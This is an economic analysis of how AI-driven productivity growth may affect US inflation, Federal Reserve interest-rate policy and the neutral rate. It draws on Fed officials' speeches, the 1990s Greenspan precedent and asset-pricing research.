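Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, used the New York Fed's model of the US economy to study what happens when people take time to recognise a lasting increase in productivity growth. If they recognise it at once, inflation falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, and real interest rates rise immediately. Under the simple policy rule, a fall of that size would lower the prescribed rate by less than 0.15 percentage points. If people recognise it only gradually, the downward pressure on inflation is larger and lasts longer, because wages and prices keep reflecting the old productivity trend.

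Williams considers gradual recognition more realistic. In a version of the model with flexible wages and prices, immediate recognition makes households consume more and work less, and investment falls sharply. Investment has usually been strong during actual periods of fast productivity growth, and the model reproduces this when people learn slowly. Professional forecasters took several years to fully recognise the changes in trend that began in the mid-1990s and mid-2000s.

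| What people know about the gain | Effect on inflation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| They do not anticipate it | Falls at first | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| They notice it gradually after it begins | Falls until wages and prices adjust | Williams |
| They notice it as soon as it begins | Falls by less than 0.1 points | Williams |
| They fully anticipate it | Rises immediately | Aldasoro and colleagues |

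Timing helps reconcile these results. In the New York Fed simulations, supply is already growing faster when people notice the productivity gain and start to spend more, whereas an anticipated gain raises spending before there is any extra supply.

Investors plainly expect large gains from AI, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in anticipation of them. Musalem therefore compares AI to a "news shock", in which news about future supply raises demand today. Economists at the St. Louis Fed have modelled such shocks this year. Musalem also cites a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero in which high share valuations help to fund AI investment. Because AI capital can do the work of labour in this model, returns do not have to fall as companies add more of it. Either a boom or a much weaker outcome can then sustain itself, and share prices help to determine which one occurs.

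Households are harder to classify. Those who own shares have become richer and spend more, as the previous section described. But someone who expects AI to take over her job has a reason to save, even if she is convinced it will make the economy more productive. Overall, the US economy in 2026 still looks closer to the anticipated case, since AI-related demand has clearly increased and the evidence of extra supply is much weaker.

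Musalem concludes that the central bank should restrain the extra demand now, and lower its rate later if productivity gains arrive and inflation eases. If it waits for the gains and they never come, inflation could stay high. Restraining demand does some harm even if the gains do come, because in the meantime some people lose work or cannot afford a house. But with core inflation at 3.3 percent, waiting for uncertain gains seems riskier than it would be at 2 percent.

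### How fast productivity is really growing

The increase in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.6 percent is large, but AI-related investment, including data centres and chips, can't explain how it began. Money and Banking shows that output per hour picked up after 2023, before that investment jumped.

Several other explanations fit the timing better. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) traces the improvement to the pandemic and the tight labour market that followed. Firms that could not find workers bought labour-saving technology. People also started many new businesses, and those that survive tend to be more productive than their older competitors. Musalem attributes most of the improvement to automation in a broad sense, which includes much besides AI.

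AI may still have contributed despite the timing, because workers can use chatbots without their employers building anything. According to a St. Louis Fed study that Money and Banking cites, workers used AI in 1.3 to 5.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024. If AI made those hours a fifth more productive (an illustrative assumption), output per hour would have been about 0.3 to 1.1 percent higher in total after two years. That is at most about half a percentage point a year, less than half of the increase in productivity growth.

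It is also unclear whether the faster growth will last. US productivity growth has alternated between long periods at around 3 percent and long periods at around 1.5 percent. Musalem's staff used a statistical method to estimate the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period, and put it at 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Productivity grew strongly in the middle of 2025, but growth then slowed to an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the fourth quarter and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

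The 3.6 percent growth in the third quarter would probably raise that estimate somewhat, but one quarter is weak evidence because the data are noisy. Williams points out that even over a full year, measured productivity growth has ranged from minus 2 to 7 percent, and statisticians often revise the figures considerably. Forecasters who changed their view of the trend with each release would usually be wrong, so it is sensible for them to adjust it slowly, although this means they will be late to recognise a real change.

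Paulson's three scenarios for productivity growth cover the possibilities fairly well. In the low one, the recent gains mostly reflect adjustments after the pandemic, and growth eventually returns to between 1 and 1.5 percent. In the middle one, AI causes a surge lasting roughly three to five years, after which growth settles at about 2.25 percent. In the high one, growth stays noticeably above that rate for the long term. The latest yearly figure of 2.1 percent is compatible with all three, and Paulson expects it will take years to tell them apart.

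### How much AI could add

Many estimates of AI's future effect on productivity start with experiments on single tasks. Researchers give some programmers, writers or customer-service agents an AI assistant and measure how much faster or better they work. Economists then estimate what share of the economy's tasks AI can help with, how many firms will use it for those tasks, and how much each use saves.

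A 2025 study by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, which Barr cites, used this method to estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Total factor productivity measures output relative to labour and capital combined, so it leaves out gains that come only from giving workers more equipment. Output per hour includes those gains. In a standard textbook model where capital earns a third of income, its growth would eventually rise by about one and a half times as much, or roughly 0.45 to 1.35 points a year. Until wages caught up, unit labour costs would grow more slowly by the same amount. Goldman Sachs put AI's current addition to core inflation at about 0.45 points, which is at the bottom of that range.

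Barr says that other studies have found much smaller or much larger gains, citing one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and another by the consulting firm McKinsey. The estimates differ mainly because of different assumptions about how quickly the technology will improve and businesses will adopt it. For example, if AI takes over or assists with tasks that make up 5 percent of production costs and makes them 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75 percent in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. If it reaches 40 percent of costs and saves 20 percent, productivity rises by 8 percent, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. The main difference between these two cases is how many tasks firms reorganise around AI, and experiments reveal much less about that than about the saving on each task.

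The experiments may also understate what AI can do now. They mostly tested assistants that helped a person with a task, whereas newer systems can carry out longer pieces of work with little supervision. AI could also speed up research. Barr calls this an "invention in the method of invention" and thinks it could bring even greater benefits, though perhaps after a long delay. Adding up savings on today's tasks would leave out most of those benefits.

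In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Productive firms may be more likely to buy AI, so the researchers used adoption rates among similar US firms to isolate the part of European adoption unrelated to a firm's own success. They found that adoption raised labour productivity by 4 percent.

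That is a one-time increase in the level of productivity, so its effect on growth depends on how fast adoption spreads. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 17 percent of businesses used AI in December 2025. The share had reached about a quarter a year later, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If the new adopters are of average size and the European result applies to them, a 4 percent gain at another 8 percent of firms would raise overall productivity by around 0.3 percent. The true figure could be higher, because large firms adopt AI more often and firms that already use it may keep finding more uses for it.

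Even large productivity gains in some industries may have a modest effect on overall productivity. Musalem cites a 1967 argument by the economist William Baumol. If AI makes legal documents very cheap, people won't necessarily buy many more of them. They may spend the savings on nursing or restaurant meals, where productivity grows slowly, and workers will move into those industries too. The slow industries then become a larger share of the economy and hold back average productivity growth.

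Barr adds that AI might be needed just to keep productivity growth near its historical trend as the effects of earlier inventions fade. So if other sources of growth were weakening, a gain of 0.9 points from AI would not raise growth from 2.6 percent to 3.5 percent.

Economists' forecasts vary widely. In a survey by Karger and colleagues that Money and Banking describes, the median forecast for productivity growth in 2050 was 2 percent a year if AI progress by 2030 is slow, 3 percent if it is moderate and 4 percent if it is rapid. The economists put the probability of rapid progress at 14 percent. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so they could not take account of models released since then. But better information about AI's capabilities would have done little to narrow their disagreement. Differing views on how a given level of capability would affect the economy explained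 16 percent of the variation in their forecasts of economic growth in 2030, about 50 times as much as differing views on what AI will be able to do.

### The J-curve

Measured productivity can dip when firms adopt AI, because they first have to train staff, buy software and change how they organise work. It can then climb well above where it started, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

Suppose a consulting firm with 100 employees produces $20 million of services a year, then takes five employees off client work to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to $19 million and hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent and unit labour costs rise by about 5 percent. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but statisticians don't count them as output. A year later the five return to client work, and AI has made everyone 10 percent more productive. Output is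 now $22 million, 16 percent more than in the previous year, so the official figures overstate the firm's progress after understating it the year before.

Earlier technologies followed a similar course. Factories gained fully from electricity only after owners redesigned them around it, which took decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Barr also cites a 2025 study of US manufacturers, which found that firms adopting AI had short-run losses, followed by larger gains for those that persisted.

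The J-curve implies that early AI adoption can add to inflation by raising costs as well as demand. It also implies that weak productivity figures are poor evidence against AI, as Money and Banking points out. But people could use this argument to excuse disappointing figures for many years. Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times would be a better test than waiting for the national total. If the J-curve explains the delay in productivity gains, productivity should already be growing faster at early adopters than at similar firms that have only just started using AI.

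The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, expects a delay of this kind. Jefferson (2026), in *New technology, old questions*, a speech he gave in San Diego on 13 November, forecast that AI would raise productive capacity "substantially but gradually", according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He called the size and timing of the gains uncertain. For comparison, he said that investment in computers, software and communications equipment had added about three-quarters of a point a year to labour productivity growth in the late 1990s, as EconoTimes' *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy* (2026) reported. (That decade is also the main precedent for Warsh's argument that AI will allow lower interest rates.)

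Jefferson did not treat these gains as a reason to ease policy now. Reuters' *Fed’s Jefferson says he is taking his policy cues from inflation* (2026) reports that he gave more weight to the path of inflation in setting rates, since the economy was growing and the labour market had stabilised. Schneider's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (2026) reports that six days later he told a conference of Brazil's central bank that the AI buildout was currently raising demand and inflation. He said productivity might put downward pressure on prices only "in the future", but gave no timeline. Gains that arrive in 2029, for example, would come too late to help with the inflation the FOMC is trying to reduce now.

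## The 1990s precedent and the case for lower interest rates

Kevin Warsh has long held that AI can raise productivity enough to contain inflation while interest rates fall, and he has compared AI with the internet boom, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). During that boom Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, kept rates steady, contrary to standard models, because he believed, correctly as it turned out, that computers were making the economy more productive.

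### Greenspan's bet

On 31 January 1996 the FOMC cut its policy rate to 5.25 percent because growth had slowed and price pressures had eased, according to the New York Fed. Growth then picked up, and by August unemployment had fallen to 5.1 percent. Laurence Meyer, who became a Federal Reserve governor in June 1996, recalls in *Inside the FOMC* that many of the staff already feared that workers would demand higher wages and set off inflation. For the September meeting the staff forecast inflation somewhat above that of recent years, because the economy had little spare capacity, pay was rising faster and the minimum wage was about to go up. The standard view was that the Fed should raise rates in such conditions.

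Greenspan distrusted the official productivity figures, which showed only weak gains even though firms were pouring money into information technology. One reason for doubt came from prices. If a firm's price is its labour cost per unit plus a margin, then, leaving materials aside:

productivity growth ≈ growth in pay − growth in prices + growth in the margin over labour costs

If pay rises by 4 percent, prices rise by 2 percent and wider profit margins account for half a point of that price increase, output per hour must be growing by about 2.5 percent, whatever the official figure is. Anderson and Kliesen give this inference in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*: pay and profit margins were both rising in the mid-1990s while prices stayed contained, so productivity growth had to be increasing.

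The official data for individual industries also looked odd. Productivity had risen fairly sharply in manufacturing, but it had apparently been falling for many years in noncorporate businesses, which mostly provide services. This was implausible, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes for September 1996. Statisticians were more likely underestimating the output of services and overestimating their prices, which would mean that productivity growth was higher than published and inflation was lower.

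Companies' own accounts supported this. Mary Daly, who began her career at the San Francisco Fed in those years, gives examples in the bank's *The AI Moment?* (2026). Shops used inventory systems to keep less stock in warehouses, and hauliers used satellite navigation to cut the miles their lorries drove empty. Some firms were redesigning whole production processes around computers.

On 24 September 1996 the FOMC voted 11 to 1 to hold the federal funds rate at 5.25 percent. The majority still thought inflation was more likely to rise than to fall, and it kept a formal bias towards raising rates. But core inflation was steady or slightly falling, and members expected any increase to be small and gradual, so they could wait. Their decision hardly committed them to the view that productivity was booming. According to the minutes, strong competition and workers' fear for their jobs were also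 holding prices down, and accelerating costs would eventually reach prices "whatever the rate of productivity growth".

Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against holding rates steady. Long periods of tight labour markets had eventually brought inflation in the past, and he wanted to act before it happened again. The minutes also record the argument that delay might force harsher rate increases later and damage the Federal Reserve's credibility. Many economists outside the Fed shared the worry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Holding Steady on Interest Rates, Fed Takes a Big Chance*.

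Six weeks later the staff still saw no change in the trend of core inflation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Current Economic and Financial Conditions* (1996). Statisticians eventually revised the productivity data. Anderson and Kliesen found in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (2011) that the new figures confirmed the committee's first impressions and put the start of the acceleration before 1995.

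### From 5.25 to 6.5 percent

The rate changes listed in the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* show that the FOMC's patience had limits.

| Period | Decisions | Policy rate afterwards, percent |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | One cut | 5.25 |
| March 1997 | One increase | 5.50 |
| September to November 1998 | Three cuts | 4.75 |
| June to November 1999 | Three increases | 5.50 |
| February to May 2000 | Three increases | 6.50 |
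| January to December 2001 | Eleven cuts | 1.75 |

The FOMC cut rates in 1998 to contain the damage after Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly failed. Productivity had little to do with the decision. The FOMC reversed those cuts in 1999 and kept raising rates, and by May 2000 the rate was 1.25 points higher than when Greenspan made his bet.

Greenspan's reasoning had also changed by February 2000, when he told Congress that faster productivity growth was raising demand more than it raised supply. He said the prospect of higher profits was driving up share prices, and shareholders were spending part of their gains. He had held rates down in 1996 because productivity was improving, but by 2000 he was raising them partly for the same reason.

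The later crash and recession did not mean that he had misjudged the technology. Williams dates the end of the productivity acceleration to the mid-2000s, several years after technology shares collapsed. He is more cautious about inflation, calling the productivity boom one of many influences that kept it low in that period. The San Francisco Fed's account mentions deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices. In 2026, by contrast, tariffs and energy costs are pushing prices up.

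### Warsh's argument

In a *Wall Street Journal* column in November 2025, shortly before President Trump picked him to lead the Federal Reserve, Warsh wrote that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, quotes the column. Spelled out, the case for lower rates runs roughly as follows:

1. AI raises the amount that the economy can produce.
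2. Total spending grows by less than this capacity, at least for a time.
3. Faster growth therefore need not raise inflation, and inflation may fall.
4. The FOMC can then set a lower policy rate than it otherwise would.

The case for lower interest rates depends as much on spending as on capacity, although most of the public debate has been about whether AI will raise capacity and by how much. Spending can easily grow faster than capacity when investors and firms expect large gains, as Greenspan concluded in 2000. The case also depends on the gains arriving soon enough to offset the extra spending that a rate cut brings.

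Warsh sounded more careful at his Senate confirmation hearing in April 2026. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, asked what would happen to policy if the productivity surge did not come. According to MeriTalk, he acknowledged that the Federal Reserve lacked the data to count on one and said it needed better data. He was more confident about output improving than about when the effects would reach the labour market. Some Republicans had doubts too, including John Kennedy of Louisiana, who attributed much of the talk about AI and productivity to "hype by people who want to sell stock".

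At his first press conference as chairman, on 17 June, Warsh said that the Federal Reserve had missed its inflation target for five years and "we're going to fix that", according to investingLive (2026). But he kept returning to productivity, and closed one press conference by saying that productivity-led growth was something to embrace, not to fear. In *My Warsh decoder ring*, the economist Ethan Harris found it odd that Warsh felt the need to affirm something nobody on the FOMC disputes. Harris took this as a sign that Warsh had stopped arguing for rate cuts but still believed the reasoning behind them.

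Harris saw another sign in Warsh's new task force on productivity and jobs, which he thought Warsh had staffed with "true believers". The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names its leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. All three have ties to companies that stand to gain from AI. Those ties don't make their views on AI wrong, but a fourth leader from a firm that had tried AI and abandoned it might have been useful.

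Warsh (2026) separated AI's promise from the next rate decision in *In Our Time*, his August speech at the Federal Reserve's yearly conference in Jackson Hole. He said AI could be "a new factor of production", alongside labour and capital, and that the potential for substantially higher growth was rising. He also said that the central bank can only infer what is happening to supply, and that the task force's recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions.

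In describing the current economy, he said that PCE inflation was 3.7 percent and that prices had risen by more than 3 percent over the year for 54 percent of the goods and services in the index, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. He said he would be "hard pressed" to describe financial conditions as restrictive. He held the central bank responsible for 65 months of elevated inflation and said that it should focus predominantly on prices. Less than three weeks later, he announced a rate increase.

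By 16 November, when he opened a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco, Warsh was describing three possible futures. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that in the best of them, workers and owners of capital share the gains broadly, growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment. In the second, growth is also high, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called these illustrations rather than forecasts, and said that some other outcome would probably prove more accurate.

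Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, noted that Warsh spent more time on AI's downsides than in earlier speeches and did not mention inflation. A year earlier, Warsh had presented lower inflation as AI's great benefit. He remained almost as optimistic about the technology, which he still thought could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above average, but he had stopped drawing a conclusion about interest rates from it, at least in public.

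### Holding a rate and cutting one

Greenspan's example supports leaving rates unchanged in a boom, but Warsh originally argued for lowering them. The rate Greenspan left unchanged was also much higher in real terms than the 2026 rate. With inflation at about 2 percent, his policy rate of 5.25 percent was a real rate of more than 3 percent. In 2026, with core inflation at 3.3 percent, the middle of the FOMC's range is a real rate of about 0.6 percent.

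The simple rule described earlier leads to a similar conclusion. With inflation at 2 percent, the real neutral rate of 2 percent that Taylor assumed in 1993, and a natural unemployment rate as high as 6 percent, the rule prescribes 4.9 percent for September 1996 (2 + 2 + 0 + 0.9). Greenspan's supposedly lenient rate was above that, while the rate at the end of 2026 is more than a percentage point below what the rule prescribes.

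Supporters of lower rates do have an answer. If AI brings inflation down from 3.3 to 2 percent and the policy rate stays where it is, the real rate rises by 1.3 points without any decision by the FOMC. A cut would then only prevent policy from tightening by itself. This is a sound argument for cutting once inflation has fallen, or is clearly falling. (It assumes that AI leaves the neutral rate where it is, which Jefferson, among others, doubts.)

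Greenspan also had to explain why core inflation wasn't rising in 1996 even though unemployment was low, and hidden productivity growth was a good explanation. Warsh has no such puzzle, because in 2026 official productivity growth is respectable and inflation is high. Greenspan's formula doesn't help much here. Prices are rising slightly faster than pay, so any productivity growth it shows has to come from wider margins over labour costs. Margins have widened, and the profits of large companies rose by more than 20 percent in the year to August, but tariffs and energy bills also widen the gap between prices and labour costs, and the formula can't separate their effects from those of productivity growth.

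### Credibility as a condition for patience

Paulson draws a different lesson from the 1990s. She thinks Greenspan was right to hold rates steady, but that he could do so safely because of his predecessor, Paul Volcker. As chairman from 1979 to 1987, Volcker had brought inflation down from double digits with very high interest rates, which also caused a deep recession. By 1996 inflation was about 2 percent, and businesses and markets trusted the Federal Reserve to act if it rose.

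That trust makes a mistake easier to correct. Suppose the FOMC holds its rate because it expects productivity gains, but the gains fail to appear and inflation rises by half a point. If firms expect inflation to return to 2 percent, they have little reason to change their plans for prices and pay, and a modest rate increase may be enough. If they have come to expect 4 percent, they will build that into next year's prices and wage offers, and the FOMC may have to push up unemployment to bring their expectations down.

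When Paulson spoke in March 2026, inflation was 2.8 percent and had been above target for about six years. She said that if inflation were at 2 percent, she would be comfortable waiting to see whether a surge in growth raised prices, but after so long above target she would give more weight to the danger of overheating. PCE inflation has since risen to 3.8 percent. She said she could also be more patient if unemployment were high, but the unemployment rate is 4 percent.

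Stable inflation expectations are weak evidence that the Federal Reserve has enough credibility to cut rates safely. Warsh said in August that most measures of medium-term expectations looked stable and that market prices showed confidence in the central bank, but he also warned that such measures "tend to look strong and durable until they don't". Investors may be calm because they expect the FOMC to raise rates. In late October, market prices implied about an 83 percent chance that it would do so in December, according to Levin.

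### Demand now, supply later

Levin, a Bloomberg columnist, objects to the timing in Warsh's thesis. He argues that AI may lower inflation in the long run but is adding to it now. The prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7 percent in a year. In the 1990s, by contrast, computers became much cheaper while firms were buying them in huge numbers.

Those who want easier policy reply that high rates could prevent the increase in supply. Dan Varroney, an economic strategist, argues in *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that if the FOMC underestimates what the economy can produce, it will restrain the investment and hiring that are expanding capacity, leaving the country with less equipment, fewer new facilities and slower productivity growth. The weak growth would then seem to confirm the FOMC's low estimate.

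The danger is real in principle, but Varroney doesn't estimate its size. The companies building data centres are also among the borrowers least sensitive to interest rates. The 1990s are some evidence against him too, since firms bought computers eagerly even though the real policy rate was above 3 percent. His argument seems stronger for firms that use AI than for those that build it. A small manufacturer may need a loan to reorganise its work around AI, and much of the hoped-for productivity growth depends on thousands of firms like it.

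A slump in AI investment would weaken Warsh's long-run case for low rates, because it would mean less capacity later, but strengthen his immediate case by reducing demand for chips and electricity now. In October, Levin thought the FOMC was right to pause while AI companies' borrowing costs were rising. He worried that Warsh, having staked so much on AI, would overreact to a minor downturn in the sector and give up on further rate increases. Levin was less troubled by a slowdown because it would free factory capacity for ordinary memory chips, and new chip factories are due to open in 2027 and 2028 anyway.

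## How AI changes the neutral interest rate

Warsh's original case for lower interest rates is strongest if AI leaves the neutral rate, r*, roughly unchanged. If AI raises r*, a policy rate that used to be neutral begins to stimulate spending, even if the FOMC holds it constant. Barr thinks AI probably does raise r*, and in February 2026 he concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

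### The price that balances saving and investment

The real neutral rate, or r*, is the real interest rate at which saving equals investment when the economy is at full employment. Suppose that at a real interest rate of 1 percent, firms and home builders want to invest $5.5 trillion a year, but people want to save only $5 trillion of what the economy can produce. Planned spending then exceeds output by half a trillion dollars, and prices rise faster. At 1.5 percent, some firms drop their weakest projects and some households save more, until the two amounts match, so r* is 1.5 percent. A central bank can keep its policy rate below r* for a while, but inflation will be higher as a result.

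Standard growth models link this price to how fast people expect to become richer. In the simplest of them:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the interest rate people would want for postponing consumption even if their incomes never grew. γ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption, such as having little now and plenty later.

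A nurse who expects her pay to double within ten years has little reason to save and might prefer to borrow, because an extra $100 is worth more to her now than it will be then. If most people expect the same, too few of them want to lend, and the interest rate has to rise until enough of them do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give an example with impatience of 1 percent and γ = 1, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 1 percent a year, the real rate is 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the real rate would be 31 percent. Economists commonly use values of γ between 0.5 and 5, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

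Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when the future could turn out badly. A version of the formula that allows for this subtracts ½γ²v, where v is the variance of consumption growth. With γ = 2, raising the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 10 percentage points lowers r by about 1.9 points, almost enough to cancel one extra point of expected growth. (Consumption in a whole country rarely varies that much, but a worker who might lose her job to AI could easily face such a risk.)

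### What pushes the neutral rate up

Barr expects firms to want more capital to take advantage of AI, and households to save less if they expect higher real wages over their working lives. Both changes raise the neutral rate, r*. He said he had modestly raised his long-run estimate of r* in 2025 because productivity was growing faster.

Borrowing by the companies building data centres may already be raising interest rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in March, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said that such borrowing was probably pushing rates up. Horwich reports that weaker housing investment is offsetting this pressure for now. Because AI borrowing can make mortgages more expensive even if the FOMC does not raise its policy rate, the neutral policy rate need not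 rise as much as bond yields.

A building boom raises the neutral rate only while the boom lasts, but faster productivity growth could keep the rate higher for decades if the growth lasts that long.

### What pushes it down

If AI shifts income from wages to profits, money goes from people who spend most of what they earn to people who save much of it. Suppose $100 billion a year goes to shareholders who spend 60 cents of each extra dollar, instead of workers who would have spent 95. Saving rises by $35 billion, and lenders have to accept a lower interest rate to find borrowers for it. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, describe a similar effect in Caballero's model of an AI boom. The gains on shares go mostly to households that save a larger part of their income as they get richer, so interest rates fall, and the low rates help sustain the high share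 prices. In 2026 this effect still looks weak, since shareholders have been spending enough of their gains to add noticeably to demand.

Workers who fear that AI will replace them also have a reason to save, in case they lose their pay. Chow and colleagues explain that in a standard model with this kind of risk, the real rate still rises by γ for each point of growth, but it starts from a lower level because the people most anxious to save will accept a low return. There is little sign of this extra saving yet, if Donovan is right that households have kept spending by saving less.

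Cheaper capital goods can reduce the demand for savings. If the price of a server halves, a company will borrow less for servers unless it buys at least twice as many. This may have held r* down when computer prices were steadily falling. In 2026 the effect is reversed because computing equipment prices have been rising, although AI could still make other machinery cheaper to design and build.

These forces need not all act at the same time. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026) that AI investment was adding to demand, so the current neutral rate might be higher than before the pandemic. She suggested that the rate could fall later, when more of the productivity gains arrive, or if well-off consumers end up with a larger share of income.

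r* would fall after the gains arrived only if growth then slowed again. By then, companies would have built most of their data centres and people would already have their higher incomes, so neither would have much reason to borrow against the future. If AI kept raising growth year after year, r* would stay high unless inequality or fear of unemployment lowered it. Cook's sequence implies a higher policy rate during the buildout and a lower one afterwards. Musalem recommends something similar because he thinks demand is rising before supply.

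### Paulson's three scenarios

Paulson quantified the long-run effect by matching each of her productivity scenarios with a long-run federal funds rate. The last column below shows the result of applying the simple policy rule described earlier to the latest inflation and unemployment figures, changing only r*.

| Scenario | Long-run productivity growth, percent | Long-run federal funds rate, nominal | The same rate less 2 percent inflation | Rate the simple rule prescribes |
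|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.65 |
| Medium | about 2.25 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 5.25 |
| High | noticeably above 2.25 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.65 |

Productivity growth is one percentage point higher in Paulson's medium scenario than at the middle of her low range, 1.25 percent, and her neutral rate is 0.6 points higher. If growth in consumption per person rises by the same amount as productivity growth, the formula would raise the neutral rate by one point with γ = 1 and by two points with γ = 2. Her estimates therefore imply a γ of about 0.6, near the low end of what economists use.

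That may be reasonable, but she took the rates from the FOMC's projections rather than deriving them from a model. The median projection was 2.5 percent before the pandemic and 3.1 percent in March 2026, when the upper end of the committee's central range was 3.5 percent. Other things also changed between the two projections. Paulson mentions demographics and the worldwide demand for savings. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Stephen Miran, as a Federal Reserve governor, argued that tariffs and other recent fiscal policy were putting strong downward pressure on the natural rate. The 0.6-point increase therefore can't all be attributed to productivity, whose effect could be smaller or larger.

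Paulson gives no figure for productivity growth in the high scenario. If each point of growth adds 0.6 points to the long-run federal funds rate, her 3.5 percent rate corresponds to growth of about 2.9 percent, which is less than the United States achieved in its best long periods. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' median growth forecast for 2050 was 4 percent if AI progress is rapid. At the same ratio, the long-run rate would be about 4.2 percent, well above Paulson's range.

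Policy at the end of 2026 looks restrictive in nominal terms but not in real terms. The middle of the FOMC's range, about 3.9 percent, is higher than all three of her nominal neutral rates, but those rates assume 2 percent inflation. At today's inflation, the real policy rate is about 0.6 percent, which is roughly neutral in her low scenario and stimulative in the other two. The comparison in real terms seems more relevant while inflation is this high, although borrowers who expect inflation to fall quickly will see their real borrowing cost as higher than 0.6 percent.

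Paulson also compared how much FOMC participants and private forecasters disagree. The FOMC's central range for the long-run rate, which leaves out the three highest and three lowest estimates, has averaged 0.7 points in width since 2023. That is twice the pre-pandemic width, though the range had narrowed a little by March. The spread of private forecasters' answers has stayed the same or shrunk since 2012 in both surveys she examined: the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters, which asks about the average three-month Treasury rate over ten years, and a New York Fed survey of market expectations. The median in both has risen along with the FOMC's.

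The professional forecasters disagree much more about productivity growth over the next ten years than about interest rates. That is odd if they believe productivity is a main influence on r*. Some may stay close to the FOMC's median, and Paulson allows that the forecasts may be similar for institutional reasons. She thinks the agreement could affect how financial conditions respond to news. If most investors plan around a rate of about 3 percent and productivity then surprises them, they may all revise their estimates together, and long-term rates could move sharply before the FOMC has decided anything.

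### What bond yields reveal about expected growth

Unlike survey respondents, bond investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, so Chow and colleagues looked for expectations of transformative AI in the yields on inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, which makes their yields real interest rates. Chow and colleagues call AI transformative if it raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real yields, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon.

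To check whether yields respond to expected growth, the 2023 paper compared real interest rates with ten-year growth forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries. Depending on the comparison, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with real rates 0.2 to 1 point higher. The average was 0.53, close to the ratio in Paulson's scenarios. But growth forecasts accounted for only 1 to 27 percent of the variation in rates. The comparisons don't establish cause, and the paper left a planned test using patent announcements unfinished.

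Even if real rates rise by only 0.53 points for each point of expected growth, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 points to real rates. Halperin said in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded that markets do not expect 30 percent growth with any strong confidence. Expected growth of 5 percent would be far harder to detect in interest rates because it would add only about 1.6 points. Long-term rates have already risen by 3 points or more since the worst of the pandemic, which Halperin attributes mainly to monetary policy.

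The test also cannot detect a small probability of a very large change. Suppose γ = 1 and investors see a 90 percent chance that consumption grows by 2 percent a year for 30 years and a 10 percent chance that it grows by 30 percent a year. The 30-year real yield would be less than 0.4 points higher than if they were certain of 2 percent, because almost all of the bond's value comes from the slow-growth case, in which people will still need the money. With even odds, the yield would be about 2.4 points higher. Current yields are evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but many could still think it quite possible.

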